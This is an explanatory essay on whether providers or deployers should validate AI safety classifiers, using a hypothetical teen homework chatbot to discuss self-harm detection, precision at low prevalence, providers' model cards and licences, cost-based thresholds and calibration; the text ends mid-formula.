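# Who should validate AI safety classifiers before they are deployed: the provider or the deployer?

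## What safety classifiers do and what validating one involves

A safety classifier is a model that labels text or images as harmful or acceptable under a stated policy. Developers of chatbots, games and online forums use classifiers to block harmful messages, pass them to a human moderator or respond in some other way. Anthropic, for example, runs a small classifier on conversations with its chatbot Claude. When the classifier detects possible suicidal thoughts, a banner directs the user to helplines.

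The provider of a safety classifier develops and releases it. A cloud host may offer it to customers, as NVIDIA, Microsoft and Groq have done with classifiers from Meta. The deployer builds it into a product, and the product's users write the messages it labels. (The EU's AI Act has its own legal definitions of "provider" and "deployer".) A host may have had no part in making the model. NVIDIA, for example, states on its page for Meta's Llama Guard 4 that it neither owns nor developed the model. Groq advises customers to configure thresholds to suit their own application.

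Before a safety classifier is released, someone has to validate it by measuring whether its errors are acceptable for the intended use. Providers commonly tell deployers to do this, but people disagree about who should. One view is that the deployer is responsible because it knows the users and how a mistake would harm them. Another is that the provider is responsible because it knows how the model was developed and can test once for many customers. A third is that the two should share the duty or hand part of it to an independent tester.

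A hypothetical five-person firm runs a homework chatbot for teenagers. None of its staff is a clinician or has trained a classifier, so the firm downloads one and relies on it to catch messages about self-harm. It has reason to expect such messages. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17, found that 54% had used chatbots for help with schoolwork and 12% had used them for emotional support or advice.

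### What goes in and what comes out

An application can run a classifier on the user's message before the language model answers, on the answer before the user sees it, or on both. According to Meta's model card for Llama Guard 4, which describes the model's uses, test results and limits, checking the input stops an unsafe request early, while checking the output lets the language model try to answer a dangerous question safely and withholds the answer only if it is unsafe. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced violations more than output filtering did but led to more refusals overall.

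With the homework chatbot, the firm wants to catch something a student wrote, so it has to check the input. If it checked only the output, a kind and harmless reply would pass, and the firm would never learn what the student had said.

Llama Guard 4 is a language model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. A developer sends it a text in a fixed layout described in Meta's documentation. The text begins with the task, which is to check for unsafe content in the messages of either the "User" or the "Agent" (the chatbot). It then lists the categories with their codes, from S1 for violent crimes to S14 for abuse of code interpreters, followed by the conversation. It ends with an instruction to judge only the last message from the named party. The developer must leave out the chatbot's reply when checking a user's message, but include both when checking the reply. The model returns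 "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it adds a line with the codes of the violated categories, such as "S1,S2".

A classifier built on a language model reaches its one-word verdict by assigning a probability to each word or word fragment it might produce next. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, the page for an earlier model in the series, explains how to use the probability of the first word or fragment as a score for "unsafe". The developer then chooses a threshold, the score above which the application flags an item. Some services supply scores directly. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide describes a hosted classifier that returns an overall flag, the categories and a score for each category.

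The wording of a category matters as much as its name. Meta's S11 category, Self-Harm, covers content that "enables, encourages, or excuses" intentional self-harm, and is worded as a limit on what AI models should create. This definition does not require Llama Guard 4 to flag a message from a student who writes that she wants to die, because she is not encouraging self-harm, though the model may well flag it anyway. OpenAI's service has a separate category for speakers who express an intent to self-harm, according to NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API* guide. A firm that compared the two products only by their category names could easily miss this difference.

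Meta trained Llama Guard 4 on a set of categories, though developers can edit the descriptions. Other classifiers, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, have no built-in policy. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the older method, in which developers label thousands of examples under a policy and train a classifier on them. That classifier never receives the policy and has to infer the boundary from the examples. gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes the deployer's written policy along with the content to judge, and returns a decision with its reasoning. The deployer can change the policy without retraining the model. However, gpt-oss-safeguard is slower and needs more computing power, and OpenAI has observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.

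Written policies are useful because applications differ in what they need to stop. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for classifiers that take such policies, makes this point. Written policies also change what a provider can test. Meta can measure how well Llama Guard 4 applies Meta's fourteen categories, but no provider can measure in advance how well its model will apply a policy that a deployer hasn't written yet.

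### Two kinds of error, and why rare harm is hard to find

A classifier can let a harmful item through or flag an acceptable one. The miss rate is the share of harmful items it lets through, though researchers more often report the share it catches, called recall or sensitivity. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable items it flags. For example, a developer reported in a post on OpenAI's forum, titled *False positive*, that the moderation model flagged "Is elimination the easiest method here?" as self-harm and violence. The question was about solving equations, and any homework chatbot might get one like it.

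A moderator looking at a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right. This is the classifier's precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful. Precision depends on the false positive rate, the false negative rate, and prevalence, which is the share of all items that are harmful.

Suppose the homework chatbot receives 100,000 messages a day, of which 0.1% are harmful, and the classifier detects 90% of the harmful ones with a false alarm rate of 2%. There are 100 harmful messages, so the classifier catches 90 and misses 10. There are 99,900 acceptable messages, and it flags 2% of them, which is 1,998. The firm therefore receives 2,088 flags a day, of which 90 are correct, a precision of about 4%. In general:

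precision = (prevalence × detection rate) ÷ (prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate)

Prevalence does most of the damage. With the same classifier and the same daily total of messages, the formula gives these results:

| Prevalence | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a balanced test set) | 45,000 | 1,000 | 98% |
| 1% | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
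| 0.1% | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |
| 0.05% | 45 | 1,999 | 2% |

The bottom row is plausible. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The rate for a homework chatbot could be higher or lower, and it also depends on what the deployer decides to count. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (2026), McBain, Zhang and colleagues ran one classifier over 620,699 public conversations with ChatGPT. They found that 0.21% of the conversations qualified when they required a real person explicitly seeking help for a psychological problem, and 4.90% when any mental health content was enough.

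Tests of commercial and open classifiers show the same drop in precision. *SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026) tested a text-safety service for platforms with young users on invented messages, about half of them harmful. For social engineering, meaning attempts to manipulate someone into giving up money or access, precision on the English messages was 95.7%. At a prevalence of 1%, the same error rates would give a precision of about 18%. The harmless messages were deliberately hard to classify, so ordinary traffic might produce fewer false alarms. The vendor also engaged the company that paid for the study. Precision on real traffic can vary widely between products. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier, cites precision of 11.4%, 31.6% and 77.7% for three classifiers on messages from actual users, a few per cent of which were harmful.

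How much low precision matters depends on what the application does with a flag. If the five people at the homework firm spent one minute reading each flag, 2,088 flags would take nearly 35 hours of their combined time a day. To make half the flags correct without missing any more students, they would need a false alarm rate below 0.1%, a twentieth of the assumed rate. If a flag only brings up a banner with a helpline number, as on Claude, then 1,998 students see a banner they did not need. That is a much smaller harm, though students who see the banner while doing algebra may learn to ignore it.

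### The steps of validation

Validation starts with the policy, and writing one requires knowing how the classifier will be used. The homework firm has to decide whether to flag an essay on the deaths in *Romeo and Juliet*, a question about a biology chapter on eating disorders, or a student who is worried about a friend. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) acknowledges that even experienced teams often struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules. It offers ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard as a starting point, but none of the six topics in the first release is specifically suicide or self-harm, so the firm would have to write that policy itself. The firm would also need to know something about the model, such as what layout the classifier expects and whether it follows an edited category or falls back on the one from its training.

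Next the deployer collects examples and has people label them under the policy. The best examples come from the product's own users, whose messages the provider normally doesn't see. Labelling requires judgement. In a study by McBain and colleagues, two researchers independently judged whether 370 conversations were about mental health. They disagreed on 22, and a third had to decide. A firm without a clinician will find such borderline cases even harder, and how they are labelled determines where the policy's boundary lies in practice.

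A deployer with labelled examples can easily count a classifier's errors, but it should count them separately for each category and language, because averages can hide large differences. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested an OpenAI moderation model on 900 simulated messages from people in a mental health crisis. It caught 42% of them overall, but under 10% for one type of crisis and 92% for another. Most of the researchers work for Verily, which makes a competing filter, and OpenAI's categories did not cover every type of crisis in the test, so the comparison favours Verily's product. The differences between categories are still a good reason to distrust a single number. NVIDIA reproduces English results from Meta's model card for Llama Guard 4, which give a recall of 69% and a false alarm rate of 11%. These are averages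 over thirteen categories, so the homework firm cannot use them to work out the miss rate for self-harm.

How well a classifier detects harm can depend as much on who is writing as on the topic. Tuzhykov found that the service missed 5% of messages from perpetrators and 36% of third-party reports of harm in progress, at least when the platform did not use the settings that the service offers for such reports. The student worried about a friend falls into the second group. In the same study, the service detected harm in Ukrainian and in mixed Ukrainian and Russian at least as often as in English. Without measuring, a deployer would probably have expected language to matter more than who was writing.

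Setting the threshold requires knowledge of both the product and the classifier. A lower threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms, and only someone who knows the product can judge how many false alarms are acceptable for each harmful message caught. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for its own content-safety service suggests that a game for children might block content at a lower level of severity than a game for adults. The deployer also has to know what the classifier's scores mean and how they become decisions. In Tuzhykov's test on gambling harm, the risk score separated harmful from harmless English messages perfectly, but the service still recommended no action on 14% of the harmful ones because of how it converted scores into actions.

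The next step is to test the whole application, because a correct flag is of little use without a sensible response. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes a mental health chatbot that alerted a team of clinicians whenever a questionnaire answer or a conversation suggested a risk of suicide. The clinicians began trying to contact people after 11.5 minutes on average, and reached 73 of the 172 who had triggered an alert. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed either figure. Nearly all of this work falls to the deployer, although it takes some knowledge of the model to spot a technical fault, such as leaving the chatbot's reply in the text when checking the student's message.

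Monitoring continues for as long as the product runs. A hosted classifier can change without the deployer doing anything. Tuzhykov sent the same 443 requests to two releases of the service on consecutive days, and the share of harmful messages it flagged rose from 90% to 97%. The vendor had changed only the software around the model. The change was an improvement, but a deployer who had set a threshold on the first day would have been running a different system on the second. A downloaded copy of Llama Guard 4 stays the same until the firm replaces it, but the students' language changes. Words such as "unalive", slang for suicide that Nelson and colleagues included in their test messages, can come into use after a provider has finished training.

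## What providers' documents tell deployers to test

A firm choosing a safety classifier often has little information besides the provider's own model cards, technical reports and product pages. Many of these contain test results, and in most of them the provider asks the deployer to do more testing. Providers differ in how much they measured, how precisely they describe the remaining work and how much help they offer.

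The homework firm might compare five products. Meta's Llama Guard 4, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and IBM's Granite Guardian are models it could download, while Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety and Amazon Bedrock Guardrails are hosted services. IBM released the latest Granite Guardian, version 4.1, in April 2026. The oldest document is the 2024 version of Microsoft's transparency note, parts of which may no longer match the product.

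### What the providers measured

Of the five, only Meta publishes both a recall and a false alarm rate. Its model card, which NVIDIA reproduces, lists a recall of 69% in English and an average of 43% across French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. The false alarm rate also falls, from 11% to 3%. Llama Guard 4 therefore flags a smaller share of both harmful and harmless content outside English, and a lower threshold might catch some of the harmful content it misses. Meta doesn't publish separate figures for the seven languages, so a firm with Spanish-speaking students can't tell how well the model works in Spanish.

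All these figures come from Meta's own test set, and they measure how well the model checks a chatbot's answers. The homework firm wants to check what students write. Meta reports that Llama Guard 4 roughly matches or exceeds its predecessor at that task too, but the card contains no error rates for it, so the firm would have to begin its own testing without a baseline.

OpenAI's main test of gpt-oss-safeguard is unusually strict. According to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the testers gave the model several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the model's labels matched the reference labels on every policy. The larger version scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, against 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, the tool that OpenAI uses internally. An item with nine correct labels and one wrong one counts as wrong, so a model can score 46.3% and still be right most of the time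 on each policy. If the larger version judged every policy independently and equally well, its score would imply about 86% accuracy on each of five policies, or about 93% on each of ten. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies or separate misses from false alarms, so the test is useful for ranking models, but the homework firm cannot work out a miss rate from it.

OpenAI and IBM also report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

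F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A deployer can't work out a classifier's precision and recall from its F1 alone. An F1 of 0.79 could belong to a classifier that catches 95% of harmful messages with a precision of 68%, or to one that catches 68% with a precision of 95%. For the homework firm, the first would miss one student in twenty and the second would miss one in three. F1 also depends on how common harmful messages are, because precision does. A classifier that catches 90% of harmful messages with a false alarm rate of 2% has an F1 of 0.94 if half the messages are harmful, and 0.08 if one in a thousand is.

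The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 82.9% on moderation examples that OpenAI released in 2022 and 79.3% on ToxicChat, a public set of chatbot queries. IBM Research's model card, *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*, reports a combined F1 of 0.79 on ten public safety tests when the model answers without first writing out its reasoning, with individual scores from 0.44 to 1.00. The combined score is slightly lower than version 3.3's 0.81.

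F1 can also change a great deal with a single setting. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, another downloadable classifier, has a strict mode that treats controversial content as unsafe and a loose mode that treats it as safe. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), one version's F1 on harmful prompts in one language was 84.8 in strict mode and 40.5 in loose mode, presumably because strict mode was closer to the policy used to label the test data. Similarly, Meta says it left competitors out of its card because their classifiers usually follow different policies, which would make a direct comparison unfair.

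Some published results do not measure how well a model classifies harm, though a hurried reader could easily think they do. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, and the larger version's scores at its highest reasoning setting ranged from 60.2% in Yoruba to 85.3% in Spanish. The model was acting as a chatbot and answering translated general-knowledge questions, which OpenAI notes does not directly assess classification under a policy. The same report gives the larger model a score of 0.864 labelled "self-harm/intent". This is the share of test conversations in which the model, again acting as a chatbot, avoided giving an unsafe answer. It does not measure what share of suicidal students the model would detect for a homework firm. OpenAI advises against using the model as a chatbot, but ran these tests because anyone who downloads it could use it that way.

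IBM's results for custom criteria need the same care. A deployer can give Granite Guardian its own rule in plain language, and balanced accuracy on one test of this ability rose from 0.458 in version 3.3 to 0.844 in version 4.1. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to items that meet the rule and items that don't, so guessing would score about 0.5. But the rules in that test were instructions such as ending an answer with a particular word, which are much easier to define than a rule for deciding whether a teenager who jokes about dying is serious.

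The two hosted services publish the least. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advertises on its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* product page that the service helps customers block "up to 88%" of harmful text and images. The page gives no test set or false alarm rate, and "up to" makes the figure a best case. Microsoft gives no error rates in its transparency note, saying there is "no universally applicable estimate of accuracy" for a service with so many uses.

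### What they ask for and what they supply

Microsoft publishes the least about accuracy but gives the most detailed instructions. It tells customers to test the service on real data before deploying it, in its intended setting and with its intended users. It also tells them to collect labeled examples, measure false positives and false negatives, choose a severity level for blocking, and check whether errors fall more heavily on some groups. Microsoft suggests starting with 50 texts or images per category and repeating the process, though it is unclear how much a customer can learn from 50 examples. It also provides an online studio with ready-made test data, where customers can try different severity levels without writing code.

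The homework firm would struggle with the first step, because Microsoft advises customers to collect the examples with their "analytics and research teams". The firm has no such teams and may have chosen the service for that reason. *Azure AI Content Safety*, a Microsoft sales page, lists "No ML experience required" as the first benefit. That is probably true of connecting the service to an application, but not of validating it. The sales page also advertises support for more than 100 languages, while the transparency note lists eight. The texts may date from different times, or Microsoft may count a language as supported before anyone has tested it thoroughly. Either way, a firm with Polish students should not rely on the larger number.

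The note also limits each request to 1,000 characters and says that shorter texts give more accurate results. Students paste whole essays into homework chatbots, so the firm would have to split each essay into pieces and test whether the classifier still labels a worrying sentence correctly without the paragraph before it.

Amazon supplies less test data but offers a more useful way to collect it. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a "detect mode", in which the service records what it would have flagged but takes no action. The homework firm could run this on real messages before launching the feature and count how many of the flags were wrong. To find the misses, someone would have to read a large number of unflagged messages, because only one message in a thousand is harmful.

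Amazon's customers also have to keep testing, because the classifier can change even if they save a version of their settings. AWS's *Test your guardrail* describes a saved version as a snapshot of the configuration. But *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* tells customers that AWS periodically updates the underlying models, that the updates apply automatically, and that customers should continue to test.

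OpenAI supplies something closer to a finished test. The teen safety policies it released in March 2026 come with labelled examples for each policy, and OpenAI tells developers to run the matching set before they release any change to the wording. This works well for catching accidental damage, but less well when a developer deliberately changes what the policy covers, because some of OpenAI's labels will then be wrong and someone will have to relabel those examples. The homework firm would have to build a set for its own self-harm policy. For developers who write a policy from scratch, OpenAI offers a guide with a sample policy and a small set of reference answers.

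IBM allows deployers to use Granite Guardian with their own definitions of risk, "but these require testing". The homework firm would need a custom definition because self-harm is not one of the model's built-in criteria. The card for version 4.1 mentions self-harm only as an example under violence, among content that promotes or depicts physical harm. Like Meta's category, this does not clearly cover a student who confides that she wants to die. IBM has published no results for a custom criterion like the one the firm would need. IBM also presents the main models as suitable for monitoring and spot checks, and suggests a smaller one where speed and cost matter more. The smaller model detects hate, abuse and profanity, so it would not help the firm.

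Meta explains in *Model Cards & Prompt formats* that it optimised Llama Guard 4 for English and expects developers to test their deployments in other languages. It also provides code for formatting the prompt correctly, which prevents one common kind of mistake but does not measure the classifier's errors.

| Provider and product | What it measured | What it published | What it asks the deployer to do | What it supplies |
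|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama Guard 4 | Messages and answers in English and seven other languages, with and without images | Recall and false alarm rate, for answers only | Test other languages | Prompt-layout code; editable categories |
| Microsoft, Azure AI Content Safety (2024 note) | Not described | No error rates | Evaluate on real data, set severity levels, compare groups, keep monitoring | Test studio with sample data; suggested start of 50 examples per category |
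| OpenAI, gpt-oss-safeguard | Several policies at once; two moderation sets; general knowledge and safety in chat | Exact-match accuracy; F1; chat scores | Write or adapt the policy; rerun the matching test set after changes | Six teen policies with labelled examples; a sample policy with reference answers |
| AWS, Bedrock Guardrails | Not described | "Up to 88%" of harmful content blocked | Keep testing, including after automatic updates | Detect mode; test window; saved settings |
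| IBM Research, Granite Guardian 4.1 | Ten public safety tests; custom rules about formatting and content | F1 for each safety test; balanced accuracy for custom rules | Test custom criteria; use only the yes/no scoring mode | Code examples and guides |

None of the five providers suggests a test result that should stop a launch. Microsoft tells customers to adjust the severity level until the balance of errors suits their needs, which is reasonable if they already know what balance they need. The homework firm could follow every instruction, find that its classifier misses 30% of messages about self-harm, and still not know whether that rate is acceptable.

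### Four devices in the documents

Providers limit what they promise about a classifier in four ways: warnings about its limits, instructions to test it, restrictions on its use and disclaimers of warranty. These often appear close together, but they place very different demands on a deployer.

A warning about a model's limits is more useful when it is specific. IBM states that it trained and tested Granite Guardian only on English, so the homework firm can check whether any of its students use other languages. Microsoft's statement that its service "might not be perfectly accurate" is too vague to check in this way. A specific warning can also be more cautious than the evidence requires. According to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, earlier versions of Granite Guardian took the top three places in GuardBench, an independent benchmark from the European Commission's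 Joint Research Centre that includes French, German, Italian and Spanish. IBM had trained those versions only on English too. The firm can't assume that version 4.1 would do as well in Italian, but it has reason to try it before ruling it out.

When a provider tells deployers to test, the homework firm is left with most of the work of validation, starting with getting permission to use students' messages about self-harm. Microsoft at least explains most of the steps. NVIDIA, which hosts Llama Guard 4, tells developers to work with their "internal model team" to make sure the model suits their industry and use. The homework firm has five employees and no such team, so this work would fall to whichever of them downloaded the model.

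A use restriction limits what the deployer may do with the model. IBM requires deployers to use Granite Guardian only for yes/no scoring, and warns that other uses may produce harmful output. OpenAI requires a particular message format for gpt-oss-safeguard, without which the model won't work correctly. The homework firm can easily comply with restrictions like these by setting the software up properly, and doesn't have to measure anything. Restrictions on harmful uses are usually in a separate acceptable use policy, and their legal force varies. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that Meta makes its policy part of the Llama 4 licence, so a breach can end the right to use the model. The paper argues that the Apache 2.0 licence, by contrast, grants such broad rights that it leaves no room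 for limits on use. This argument applies to models like gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI releases under Apache 2.0 together with a usage policy.

A disclaimer of warranty is a licence term in which the provider declines to promise that the model works. It leaves the deployer with the loss if the model fails, to the extent that courts uphold it, but does not require the deployer to do anything. Chae and colleagues compared five widely used open-source licences, including Apache 2.0 and MIT, and all five contain a disclaimer or limitation of liability. Granite Guardian and gpt-oss-safeguard both come under Apache 2.0. If the homework firm spent three months validating Granite Guardian and the model then failed because of a flaw in IBM's training data, the disclaimer would still be in the licence.

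Providers' warnings and testing instructions are easiest to defend when they are combined, so that the deployer learns where to look from a specific warning and how to test from an instruction with test data attached. The weakest combination is a vague warning followed by a disclaimer, because the deployer then carries the risk without learning anything about it.

### How typical these documents are

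Chae and colleagues looked at the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, as of 11 January 2026. They searched each model card for safety-related words based on risk categories from the US standards agency NIST, and recorded whether the developer had provided an acceptable use policy and a licence. The study covers openly downloadable models in general rather than safety classifiers specifically, whose developers may write more about safety than most.

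| Document or content | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| Explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| Acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

Almost every model has a card, and three in four cards contain something about safety. But Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often rely on general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model "may generate harmful content", without explaining how the developer tested the model, what failures appeared or under what conditions safety gets worse. They conclude that deployers cannot easily reproduce such claims or use them to assess risk, and propose a more detailed "safety card".

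The count of cards that mention safety is probably too high. The search terms for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks include "danger" and any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that praised a model's reasoning capabilities would count as mentioning these risks. This may help explain why 256 of the 500 cards were counted. Chae and colleagues also say that safety sections are "frequently" too vague to use, but they base this on reading the cards and do not give a count. Their judgement is plausible, and Microsoft's remark about imperfect accuracy would fit it.

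Their finding about popularity is better supported, although it uses the same word counts. The number of downloads had almost no relationship with how much a card covered (R² below 0.01, meaning that popularity explained less than 1% of the variation). The developer mattered much more. Meta's and Google's cards contained many of the search words, while the cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. On this evidence, a small firm shouldn't assume that a model with millions of downloads has good documentation, even though many people depend on the model.

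### Passing the work along

A classifier often passes through several organisations before it reaches a product, and each can add its own instruction to test. Meta asks deployers to test Llama Guard 4, and NVIDIA adds its own request. IBM asks deployers to test custom criteria in Granite Guardian. Ollama distributes models for people to run on their own computers, and Ollama's *Granite Guardian 4.1* repeats IBM's request, adding that the tests should happen before production use. It also reprints some of IBM's results, so the homework firm would get more advice from Ollama than from IBM directly, but no additional evidence.

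Widder and Nafus (2023), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"*, offer an explanation for this pattern. They interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects about the questions in ethics guidelines, such as how a system might cause harm. The engineers often did not see these questions as theirs to answer. Different people build and combine the modules in modern software, and someone who makes one module can sincerely believe that the harm is the responsibility of whoever made the previous one or whoever will use it next. The work can go undone even if each of them is behaving reasonably within the limits of the job.

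Interviews with 27 people cannot establish how often this happens, and Widder and Nafus were not studying safety classifiers. But their account fits how responsibility is divided in the homework example. IBM cannot test a self-harm policy that the firm hasn't written, and the firm may reasonably assume that a company of IBM's size has already tested for something as obvious as self-harm. If neither tests the classifier on suicidal messages, the first ones it processes will come from the students.

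### The case for being candid about limits

Providers have a good answer to the complaint that they are passing on their work, which is that admitting nobody has tested a classifier for a given use is better than falsely assuring customers it will work there. None of the five makes exactly this argument, but OpenAI comes close in the announcement of its teen policies, which it calls a starting point and not a guarantee of teen safety. It reasons that developers are "best positioned to understand the risks" of their own products. Microsoft uses similar reasoning when it refuses to give a single accuracy figure. That reasoning is sound, because precision falls sharply when harm is rare, and some customers would have believed a figure such as "98% precise" even where it did not apply to their use.

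This is a strong argument against publishing a single universal figure, but a much weaker one against publishing any figures at all. Meta reports error rates on a test set that it describes, for languages that it names, and warns readers about categories such as defamation and elections, where the classifier may lack current facts. Its figures are unflattering, with a recall of 43% outside English, which makes them more useful to a deployer. Microsoft could publish similar figures for its eight languages and four categories of harm without claiming that they would hold in a children's game or a homework chatbot.

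To be candid about a classifier's limits, a provider must also have looked for them. A provider that writes "We tested this only in English" is disclosing a known gap. If it writes "Performance may vary", a deployer can't tell whether it investigated thoroughly or not at all.

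## The case for making deployers responsible

The homework firm decided to serve teenagers, to let them write about anything they like, and to rely on a classifier to find those at risk. It will also decide what happens when the classifier flags someone. The classifier's provider made none of these decisions and may not know that the firm exists. Those who would make deployers responsible argue that whoever chooses a use for a classifier should have to check that it works well enough for that use. They think a firm that can't check this should pick another classifier or another use.

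Many providers think deployers should be responsible. OpenAI writes of gpt-oss-safeguard that "the developer always decides what policy to use", where "developer" means the deployer. Meta's *Llama Protections* tells deployers that there is "no one-size-fits-all guardrail detection", and Meta's *Responsible Use Guide*, written for an earlier generation of its open models, promises to put the developer "in the driver seat". These companies benefit from this view because it leaves them with less work and less of the blame. But people who would regulate the uses of AI rather than the models reach a similar conclusion, because a rule for a model has to suit every possible use, while a rule for homework chatbots can require exactly what teenagers need.

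### What counts as harmful

Some services exist to provide content that others have to block. Murders belong in the stories on an adult fiction site but not in those on a children's service. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the social network X permits adult content that some Reddit communities forbid.

Services differ in what they need a classifier to catch, as well as in how strict they are. In *Measuring What Matters*, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) describe how Singapore's government technology agency tests its chatbots. They note that a maker of aerospace parts may care little about hateful content but a great deal about wrong technical answers, while the maker of a companion chatbot may have the opposite priorities. Their own agency tests for political content because the public expects civil servants to be neutral. They also describe a refund chatbot whose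 owner doesn't want it to discuss self-harm at all. A general classifier would pass a kind and safe reply about self-harm, even though this owner would want it blocked.

Moving the boundary of harm can also change how well a classifier works. Ding and colleagues built a test of 4,000 prompts and answers, sorted them into five levels of severity, and scored classifiers under strict, moderate and loose definitions of harm. They chose a new threshold for each definition, but Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts still fell from 83.0 under the strict definition to 67.1 under the loose one. Part of this drop is arithmetic, since half the items count as harmful under the strict definition and only a quarter under the loose one, and F1 tends to fall with prevalence. The result for Llama Guard 3 is more worrying. It scored 66.7 under the strict definition, which is exactly what a classifier would score by flagging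 everything. (Ding and colleagues were also presenting a classifier of their own, which did better.)

However, many harms are the same everywhere. Instructions for making a nerve agent are unacceptable on both a fiction site and a homework chatbot. Meta designed Llama Guard 3 to support a standard list of hazards from the industry consortium MLCommons, which would be of little use if every deployer needed a different list. In the test by Ding and colleagues, three quarters of the items have the same label under all three definitions. Ding and colleagues chose that proportion, so real traffic may differ, but a provider could measure errors on items whose labels stay the same once for all its customers.

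The argument from context therefore applies to only part of validation. Nearly every service would want to detect a user who writes that she plans to kill herself tonight, so a provider has no excuse for not testing whether its classifier does. But only the homework firm can decide what to do about a student who says that chemistry makes him want to die.

### The threshold rule

Two services that agree on what is harmful may still need different thresholds, because their mistakes have different costs. Suppose a classifier gives a message a probability *p* of being harmful. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of each choice is:

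- flagging the message: (1 − *p*) × C_FP
- letting it through: *p* × C_FN

The service should flag the message when flagging is cheaper, which is when (1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN. Rearranging gives the rule:

flag when *p* > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derived a more general version that also allows for the costs of correct decisions. Only the ratio between the costs matters, so they don't have to be measured in money. The homework firm has to decide how many unnecessary alarms it would accept to avoid one miss, but it doesn't have to put a price on a student's life.

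A children's service might weight a false alarm at 1 and a miss at 99, which makes its threshold 1 ÷ (1 + 99) = 0.01. An adult fiction site might also weight a false alarm at 1 but a miss at only 4, because its readers chose to read dark material. Its threshold is then 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2.

Suppose both services receive a message with a 5% chance of being harmful. Flagging it has an expected loss of 0.95 at either service. Letting it through has an expected loss of 0.05 × 99 = 4.95 at the children's service and 0.05 × 4 = 0.20 at the fiction site, so only the children's service should flag it. The same is true of every message with a probability of harm between 1% and 20%. If the provider chose a compromise threshold of 10%, the children's service would let through messages with a 9% chance of being harmful, and the fiction site would block stories that were 89% likely to be fine. No single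 threshold is right for both services, and the provider doesn't know how either one weighs its mistakes.

### When a score is not a probability

The rule works only if the classifier's scores are calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the messages with a score of 0.2 are harmful, and so on for every other score. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with weather forecasts published in 1920. It rained after 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts that gave a 40% to 49% chance of rain, so those forecasts were slightly too low.

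Safety classifiers' confidence scores can be much less accurate. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) grouped classifiers' verdicts by confidence and compared the confidence in each group with the share of verdicts that were correct. For Llama Guard 4, the average gap was 12.7 percentage points across seven test sets, ranging from 3.4 to 27.1. The paper's own classifier had an average gap of 8.75 points. A children's service with a threshold of 0.01 needs a classifier that can tell a 0.5% chance of harm from a 2% chance. The average gap can't show whether a classifier does this, because it is calculated over the whole range of scores. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model can support the best decisions even if its scores are accurate only around the threshold. Deployers with different thresholds would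 therefore need to check different parts of the range.

Some classifiers give the deployer almost nothing to adjust. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine classifiers and found that they were generally overconfident, with several giving most of their verdicts at 90% to 100% confidence. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a more extreme case, a classifier that writes out its reasoning before its verdict. It put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, so moving the threshold from 0.01 to 0.2 would change almost nothing. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1%, this classifier kept only about a tenth of its recall. Their own classifier, which gives no reasoning, had an average calibration gap of 4.3 points, which they reduced to 1.5 by rescaling the scores with a single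 number. Much of the quality of the scores therefore depends on the provider.

Even perfect calibration on a provider's test set can fail in use, because harm is usually much rarer there. Elkan gives a correction for cases where prevalence changes but harmful and acceptable messages each look the same as before. It uses odds, meaning the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm:

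new odds = old odds × (odds of harm in the service ÷ odds of harm in the test set)

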